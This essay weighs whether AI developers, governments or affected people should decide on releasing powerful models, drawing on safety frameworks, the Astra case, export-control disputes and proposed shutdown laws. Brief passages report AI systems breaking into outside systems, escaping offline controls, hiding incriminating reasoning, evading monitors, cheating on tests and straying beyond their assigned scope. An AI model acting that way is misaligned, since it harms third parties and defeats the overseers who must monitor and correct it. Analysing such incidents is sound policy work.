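Liability also deters a company less once the possible damages exceed everything it has. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few companies could pay for that. Concern for reputation is a limited deterrent too. Customers can punish a careless developer by leaving, but a victim that never used the model, such as a foreign bank, cannot.

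### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers called this a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

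In May OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called staged release. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, four outside research organisations examined the model, including the unreleased full version.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. On a ten-point scale, the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed, for four ideologies, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this too unreliable to use alone.

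OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and concluded that the previous nine months had taught the company a good deal about publishing AI responsibly. OpenAI presented the process as a test case for developers of later, more powerful models.

Nobody forced OpenAI to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model, and it used the time to learn and shared what it found. But the absence of misuse may mean either that the delay prevented harm or that there was little harm to prevent. Much of the useful evidence also came from outsiders, which counts against the idea that a developer knows enough by itself. OpenAI did not fully control the timing either, because withholding a model delays access only until someone else publishes a similar one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August it had spoken to more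 than five groups that had replicated the model.

### How developers bind themselves

OpenAI worked out its approach to GPT-2 as it went along. Since 2023 developers have written rules in advance, which lets them set a limit before they know how much money a particular model would make.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to having stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given capability, such as helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December.

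The current version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and needs them even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

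- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

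Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help choose its directors. The policy ordinarily gives the Trust no veto over a release, but the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

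### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so it shows how such a framework works under pressure. After the announcement of 7 August, the company tightened security and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the company's training and attributed it to both the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

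As testing continued, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

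The same document said the safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Separate monitoring systems backed up Astra's refusals. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved its advanced cyber abilities for testers.

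OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The framework required OpenAI to look for a particular danger, and the finding delayed the model. It is less clear whether the company followed its own rules. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. It could reply that it did not confirm the Critical rating until September, when the safeguards were ready. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical,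 but on 18 August it still described a revision as a future step.

The standard for release is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In 2025, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text does not specify how certain the company must be. In these announcements, OpenAI states its conclusion but not what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

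### Judging one's own case

A developer earns money from a release that it has itself judged safe. This can bias the judgment even when its staff are honest, because they choose which tests to run, how to interpret an unclear result and when they have enough evidence, and each choice can slightly favour the answer the company wants. Withholding a model can also be profitable, because having a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity and the customers who get exclusive access value it.

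Astra shows why outside tests matter. OpenAI reported that the model was much more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra strayed outside its assignment far more often than Sol. The tests differed, so both results can be correct. Still, anyone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have had a more favourable view of Astra, and the institute's figures came out only after the release.

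Anthropic seems to accept the principle. Its policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, which would exclude its own chief executive. The policy adds that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI has made a smaller concession by admitting outside assessors, whom it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

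### Rules the company can rewrite

Anthropic's first policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's three reasons were that test results were too ambiguous to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world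 might be less safe.

That argument is serious, and the policy does keep some promises to delay models that could greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic will hold such a model back if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until it can too. But neither promise applies if several companies are racing and some are careless. A later version clarifies that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit. It always had that freedom, and the old pledge mattered because it required the company to pause under certain conditions.

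People had relied on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a binding commitment. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the change to the policy, one participant recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

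Smaller changes follow the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision removed mass manipulation from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other company policies would deal with it.

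Each revision may have been sensible, since people writing rules in 2023 could not anticipate the models of 2026. Legislatures amend their laws too, but an amendment needs votes from people who may oppose it, and voters can remove the legislators. Anthropic's executives propose changes to the policy, its board approves them after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the earlier version.

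### Withheld models are still in use

Developers use their unreleased models, although the ownership argument treats these models as idle. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

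The developers' own accounts support him. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. According to ITHome, OpenAI employees can give internal models access to the wider internet, the company's code and its staff messaging system. On 20 September a model still in training exploited a configuration error to get past the controls meant to keep it offline. A model the company has never released can therefore harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Withholding a model also leaves the company with a powerful tool that its competitors and critics lack.

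The frameworks cover some of this. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. Anthropic includes an internal model in its published risk reports if it decides the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. In both cases the company judges whether the rule applies. Some proposals for regulation would leave the same gap. One in Just Security would let regulators block a dangerous model, but only once the developer wants to make it broadly available.

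### What a costly pause shows

Defenders of the developers can reply that these companies have held back even when it was against their commercial interests. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to do these things, so its actions are evidence of good faith.

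The evidence has limits. The cost figures come from OpenAI. The August pause followed a break-in that had already harmed another company, and a second break-in would have been expensive for OpenAI too, so self-interest explains part of the caution. Even a company acting in good faith can misread an ambiguous test.

Above all, one company's restraint doesn't show what another will do. Just Security found Anthropic's handling of Mythos reasonable but asked what would happen if the next such model came from a company that preferred rapid release, or one that published the weights. If being a developer is enough to give a company the right to decide, those companies would have that right too.

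## The case for letting governments decide

A law can bind both companies that want to release quickly and those that hold back, so the least careful developer no longer determines how quickly the others release. Only a government can make them all stop at once, at least within its territory. Supporters of public control add that officials answer to voters, know about threats that companies cannot see, and may have to defend their decisions in court. The value of these advantages depends on whether officials act under a law written for the purpose or by private letter.

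### Mandate and secret information

A developer's executives answer to its board and investors, whereas a governor answers to people whom the model may harm. Lazar, and Battisti and Mannelli, therefore argue that the right to decide for others comes from democratic authorisation. Public pressure can also change policy. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the reversal to growing public alarm.

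But elections give officials only a loose mandate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) describes what the candidates said before California's November election for governor. The Republican, Steve Hilton, called the kill switch "a gimmick". The Democrat, Xavier Becerra, promised "firm guardrails" but did not say whether he would adopt Newsom's plans. Voters elected Becerra without knowing whether he would support a state power to shut models down, which he endorsed two weeks later.

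Governments also have a claim to decide because they hold secret information. A developer can measure what its model does in tests, but it usually cannot tell whether a foreign intelligence service has found a way around the safeguards. This is a good reason for officials to see the developer's results, and perhaps to overrule it. The executive order of June 2026 relies on this advantage when it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. However, secrecy can also hide a weak case. Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence for the June directive. Officials could show secret evidence to a judge or a committee of legislators without publishing it, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify preventing anyone outside the department from checking the evidence.

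### The drinking-water comparison

Connor Leahy's remark about toxic waste in drinking water rests on the principle that the people who create a danger should not set the limit on it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on contaminants in drinking water under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. It proposes each limit, publishes its reasons and takes public comments. The final limit applies to every supplier of the same kind, and those who object can challenge it in court.

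Leahy's comparison therefore supports governing by published, general rules much more than it supports letting officials decide about one model at a time, using a threshold the public cannot see.

The comparison with arsenic in drinking water is also imperfect. A laboratory can measure arsenic, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a bypass was. Nobody wants arsenic in their water, but a hospital's security staff do want a model that can find software flaws. Limiting that ability protects the hospital from some attackers but also takes a tool away from its defenders.

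### Acting by statute and acting by letter

Legislators who write a statute for restricting AI models decide in advance who may restrict a model, on what evidence, and how the developer can object. Officials who act through a private letter or a request instead decide these matters as they go. The administration only asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so courts had no order to strike down, and a company left off the list of early customers had no rule to appeal to.

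The Commerce Department claimed statutory authority for the directive against Anthropic's models. But Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, not to decide how safe an AI model must be before Americans can use it.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union's AI Act gives officials powers designed for AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the developer withdraw or recall it, but the Commission would normally take several steps first.

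The Commission's AI Office can first ask the developer for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an inquiry by warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. If the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate such a risk, it can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can demand API access or the source code. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers changes, and the Commission can make those changes binding.

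Before it imposes a measure, the Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first and hear the developer's response soon afterwards. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

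Anthropic had nothing like this procedure in June. The Commission still has a lot of discretion, though. It needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it can tell a developer to reduce that risk, but Article 93 lets it restrict or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is optional. Developers also don't need approval before a release, so the Commission might not act until after people have copied a model's weights. And the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which makes it a poor tool against break-ins by unreleased models.

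### Does export control law reach a model on a server?

Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under the export regulations, a company exports goods, software or technology when it sends them out of the country. It also makes an export, called a "deemed export", when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Giving a foreign engineer the source code for a controlled model could plausibly count as a deemed export by Anthropic. A customer who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, while the code and weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

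The Commerce Department's past advice makes its position harder to defend. In 2009 it told cloud-computing companies that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no controlled item. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over a network, but the Senate never passed it. The House would have had little reason to vote for the bill if existing law had clearly covered remote use.

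The government could reply that an answer from Claude can contain technology. If the model writes working code for breaking into a system and sends it abroad, that may be an export even if ordinary use of the model is not. This argument would justify blocking certain answers more easily than banning every foreign user on every subject. The government also has powers over help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies, but those powers are a weak basis for a ban that covered a French accountant and Anthropic's staff. The department lifted the directive before any court ruled on the question.

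Even some people who favour government control disliked the department's use of an export law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who wants a federal shutdown power, called it awkward, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that even if the government's decision was justified, officials had scrambled to use "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI.

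### Notice and a hearing

The same commentary complained that the company received no due process. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Courts usually apply a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that extra safeguards would prevent, and how much those safeguards would burden the government.

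In June Anthropic stood to lose sales of a leading product. The two sides disagreed about what the bypass let people do, so a mistake was quite possible, and with written reasons Anthropic would have known which claim it had to answer. But if officials sincerely believed that criminals might use the bypass that weekend, they had a strong interest in acting at once.

Urgency can delay a hearing, but it does not usually remove the right to one. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a cold store without hearing the owner first, because the owner could sue afterwards. National security does not remove the right either. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified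 evidence and let it respond. By this reasoning, the government could cut off foreign access immediately but had to give Anthropic the unclassified evidence and a prompt chance to answer it.

The government would have a serious reply, because the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but it can't challenge a decision just because the evidence was weak. The argument that governments answer to courts is therefore weakest in the area of law that officials used in June.

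### A federal power to stop a model

Several bills would replace improvised orders with a defined power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, for example by stopping public sales while letting vetted defenders keep the model.

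An order would begin as a provisional one, and the Secretary could then make it final.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary view that the risk exists | A written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons |
| What the developer gets first | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | A hearing on the provisional order, if the developer asked for one in time |
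| How long it can last | 45 days | 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding |
| Who learns of it | The developer, and congressional committees within three days | The same, and the public, with sensitive parts removed |
| What a court can do | Hear constitutional claims only, until there is a final order | Set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful |

A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

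Under these rules, the government would have needed a stronger case in June, because it would have had to argue that the bypass created an imminent danger on the bill's scale. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic's claim that eight other models could write the same exploit would have mattered. The government could have answered that another clause exempts a model's output only when people can find much the same information outside AI models.

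The courts might still not have been involved. The directive lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the bill seems to leave the developer with only a constitutional claim. The official who conducts the hearing may work for the Secretary who issued the order.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill explicitly names the President. However, an administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping a commercial advantage over China, could argue that the limit did not apply.

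Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects instead that the bill would still leave the first decision to release a dangerous model with its developer, which has a strong incentive to find that the benefits outweigh the risks. A 2025 Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would take that decision away from developers. They would have to submit the most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

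Lieu's bill, which he introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would mainly require companies to have the technical means to cut off users, slow a model down or stop it entirely. The bill generally covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company that refused an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

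None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for strict regulation, expects the new Congress to be more willing to act. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Wiblin thinks kill switches might get that many votes but stronger measures would not.

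### California's proposals

California may act sooner. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that state agencies had prepared with four outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift it once the danger had passed.

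The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards for every developer and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap would also cover companies' internal work that never leads to a release.

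In one respect California's plan protects developers better than the FRONTIER Act does, because a judge could suspend a mistaken order within days.

The plan has no legal force yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin warns that a law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force at once with a two-thirds vote, or pass it by simple majority in a special session and wait about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law by arguing that it restricts free speech, tries to regulate beyond the state's borders, or denies due process.

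Congress could also limit state powers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Emergency shutdown is not on that list. If both measures passed as written, California might keep the power to stop a model but lose many of the rules that would help officials know when to use it.

### When an elected government acts badly

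Officials who can stop a model can also use that power against a company they dislike. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a magazine article highly critical of the decision, says they did so because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Fifteen weeks later the same administration issued the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

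This does not show that the directive was a punishment. Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, which gave officials another reason to act, and the administration lifted the controls within three weeks. But when officials have already punished a company and then act against it again without publishing their evidence, outsiders have no good way to rule out punishment as the motive.

Even a fair American process would leave out many of the people it affects. The June directive barred foreigners as a class, and those abroad could not vote against the officials responsible. They had little hope in American courts either, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. The European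 Commission can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but the AI Act gives it no power to make an American company supply a model to a European hospital.

Defenders of public control can answer that people have more ways to correct a government than a company. People who object to OpenAI's release decisions cannot vote out its directors. A month after the supply-chain designation, the Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's information security chief to review any new designations. If the chief finds one improper, state agencies will get guidance so they can keep buying from the company. Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain the text of the White House framework. In November voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

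This is a good answer when a bad decision lasts for months or years. It is weaker for an order like the June directive, which ended through private negotiation before voters could respond. It also fails when the government wrongly permits a release that nobody can undo.

Anthropic suffered most from the government's power in 2026, but even when it objected to the directive in June, it said it wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. That month its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement, which he compared to having a brake as well as an accelerator, Mandiner reported. In November Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, welcomed California's report, although in the remarks Jefferson Public Radio quoted, he singled out independent evaluation and not the shutdown power.

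Anthropic has self-interested reasons for taking this position. Clear rules would protect it from another surprise from the government, and a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. Still, a developer that accepts a government veto no longer claims the final decision. The remaining dispute is over who must act first. Hawley and Blumenthal would make the developer wait for the government before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the government steps in. This difference is decisive for open weights because no later order can recall them.

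## The case for giving affected people a say

Some people think that those affected by a powerful AI model should have a say in who may use it, or at least enough information to judge whether whoever decides has the right to do so. For example, a bank in Kenya has no part in OpenAI's decisions, and its staff cannot vote in American elections, but a model that finds flaws in the widely used software the bank runs can change how safe the bank is.

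### Risk without consent

A developer that releases a powerful model exposes people to dangers they never agreed to. Its customers accept terms of service, but hospital patients who have accepted nothing can be harmed when criminals use the model to attack their hospital. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Consent usually separates surgery from assault, so its absence looks like a serious objection.

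On its own, this objection would forbid too much. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. Societies accept traffic because most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, insurance pays many of the victims, and in a democracy an elected legislature sets the speed limits. Pedestrians never consented to any particular driver, but they have some influence over the rules. The bank in Kenya has no such influence over the release of an American model, and it would struggle to get compensation.

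Developers do not consult affected organisations, such as banks, about restrictions either. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, other organisations could not use it to search their own systems for flaws. Many people think that releasing a model needs more justification than withholding it, because a release adds a danger while withholding leaves people exposed to an existing one. But both decisions change the risks faced by people who had no part in them. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for hearing from those people than for keeping models closed.

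### Lazar's argument from power to explanation

Lazar's argument does not depend on anyone coming to harm. Lazar starts from the power that some people hold over others and reaches his conclusion in five steps:

1. Some companies and governments use computational systems to govern people.
2. Power over other people conflicts, on the face of it, with individual freedom, equality and collective self-determination.
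3. When the stakes are high, governing is therefore permissible only if the powerful follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern, unless an extremely valuable goal leaves no alternative.
4. The powerful can meet those conditions only if the people they govern can find out whether they do.
5. People can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

Lazar concludes that those who govern owe explanations to the community they govern.

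The conflict with freedom, equality and self-determination arises even when a company means well. Its users still risk wrongful interference, are subordinate to the company and do not control the terms on which they live. A good enough result can outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks something regrettable remains. He compares the case to that of a wise and kindly dictator, whom people still have good reason to overthrow.

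Proper procedure limits power to the minimum its purpose requires. The powerful must apply clear rules that people know in advance. Anyone who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and respond to it, and the public or its representatives must be able to challenge the powerful and eventually replace them. Authority is a separate requirement, which Lazar bases on democratic authorisation.

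Lazar argues that authority requires public knowledge by comparing authorisation with consent. If a woman lets a friend borrow her car while she is abroad but tells nobody else, a neighbour who sees the friend driving away still has reason to stop him. People cannot act on a permission they have no way to know about. They also cannot give informed consent to something hidden from them, or withdraw permission if they cannot tell whether it is still in force.

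In Lazar's view, a company that governs without authority wrongs the whole community, because the community has a collective right to determine who governs it. A developer would therefore owe reasons to more people than the applicants it turns down. Even if it sent a rejected researcher a full explanation in a private letter, everyone else would still be unable to judge the company.

The duty would require a developer to make available whatever a reasonably competent citizen needs to judge the system of decisions as a whole. For vetted access, that would include the criteria, the kind of evidence the company relies on, who makes the decision and where their authority comes from. The developer would not have to explain every decision or the inner workings of its model.

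Some of this information could help attackers. Lazar replies that the powerful can explain themselves to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces should do with their use of AI. Under his argument, the threshold in the June 2026 executive order could stay classified if the legislators responsible for oversight could examine it. His argument gives much less support to the secrecy around the White House's framework, because officials would not say in August who had seen it.

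The argument that results matter more than explanations is stronger for medicine than for release decisions. Patients reasonably prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar points out that trials can verify the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Release decisions rarely have these advantages. Nobody can run a controlled trial comparing a world with the model to one without it, and a developer profits from sales that may endanger others.

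### Does controlling access count as governing?

Lazar uses "governing" to mean setting and enforcing an institution's norms. He counts a chatbot's refusals as an example, because the company's rules determine what the model will do for people. He notes that companies often govern because legislators have left gaps in the law.

A single decision not to sell a product fits the definition poorly. OpenAI set no rule for anyone outside the company when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A vetted-access programme fits much better. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could search for software flaws with its most capable tool, and could enforce its terms by cutting off their access. Fable 5's classifiers enforce a rule about which security work the public may do with the model. The more software repair depends on such models, the more these rules determine how that shared activity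 works.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to enforce rules on users, so it changes everyone's risks without governing anyone. Lazar reserves his strictest standards for governing, so his argument is weaker for open weights than for vetted access, even though nobody can recall the weights. A principle based on who bears the effects would apply just as strongly to open weights.

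A government that restricts a model is clearly governing, but it is harder to say whom it governs. Lazar assumes a political community that can authorise its rulers, and the users of a frontier model do not form one.

### Rules that a community has made

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) argues that companies cannot make up for the missing community by improving their own procedures. He examines Anthropic's practice of training its models to follow a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. He grants that people can read and debate the list, which makes the system as a whole less opaque. But he says that a company that writes the principles alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices, and that people have no reason to regard the result as their own law.

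Abiri proposes that citizens write the constitution, the written principles on which AI models are trained, through public hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies. Every frontier model operating in the jurisdiction would then have to follow it, whether a company or a public agency ran the model. He presents this as a thought experiment and openly assumes that AI will transform power relations and that this kind of training works as its developers claim.

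His proposal concerns how a model behaves, but the reasoning applies equally to who may use it. Suppose Anthropic published careful criteria for vetted access, hired an independent panel to apply them and gave reasons for each refusal. Applicants would be treated more fairly, but Anthropic would still have given itself the authority to choose and decided which considerations should count.

In his 2026 paper, Abiri distinguishes the forms of law from its source. What he calls thin legality requires public, stable rules that trained staff apply consistently. Thick legality also requires that a political community makes the rules and can revise them. The developers' safety frameworks, with their numbered versions and formal thresholds, are a good example of thin legality. Abiri argues that when companies imitate public institutions, "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship".

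To give the public authorship of important rules, Abiri would have them made by bodies that people already recognise as lawmakers, such as legislatures and agencies, or set out in industry codes that a regulator supervises. Officials should explain the rules in forms familiar to the public, and people should have a credible way to challenge decisions. The body that adopts the rules should not only consult the public but also follow its recommendations or justify departing from them. Abiri would apply these requirements only to systems that substantially affect people's speech, opportunities or legal position.

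Because Abiri defines legitimacy as a belief, his argument can explain why the public might reject a developer's authority, but it can't establish whether the public would be right to do so. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where orderly legal form made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents. That finding shows how easily people can accept an authority that has no right to decide. To reach a conclusion about rights, Abiri's argument needs a premise like Lazar's, that governing requires authorisation.

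Giving affected people a say suits some decisions better than others. Abiri doubts that people everywhere would recognise one global set of rules, so he suggests that countries add their own rules to a common base. This can work for a model's answers, which a developer can vary between Germany and Japan. But weights published in one country can be downloaded in any other, so a country that permits publication decides for all the rest.

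### The affected and the subjected

If affected people should have a say, someone has to work out who they are. Political theorists call this "the boundary problem". *Proximity Principle Adieu* points out that the name suggests the answer is a line on a map.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they barely control. Under the rival all-subjected principle, only people bound by a rule need a say in making it.

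There are good arguments for the rival principle. A state that commands people and punishes them for disobeying treats them in an unusual way, which needs a special justification. Merely affecting people is far more common. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the one across the street, but that shop's owner had no right to vote on the opening.

The two principles differ on who should have a say in a release. If criminals use Fable 5 to attack a hospital, its patients are affected, but no rule of Anthropic's binds them. The all-subjected principle would therefore give a say to Anthropic's customers, who must follow its terms, but not to the patients. This seems backwards, since only the customers chose to take part.

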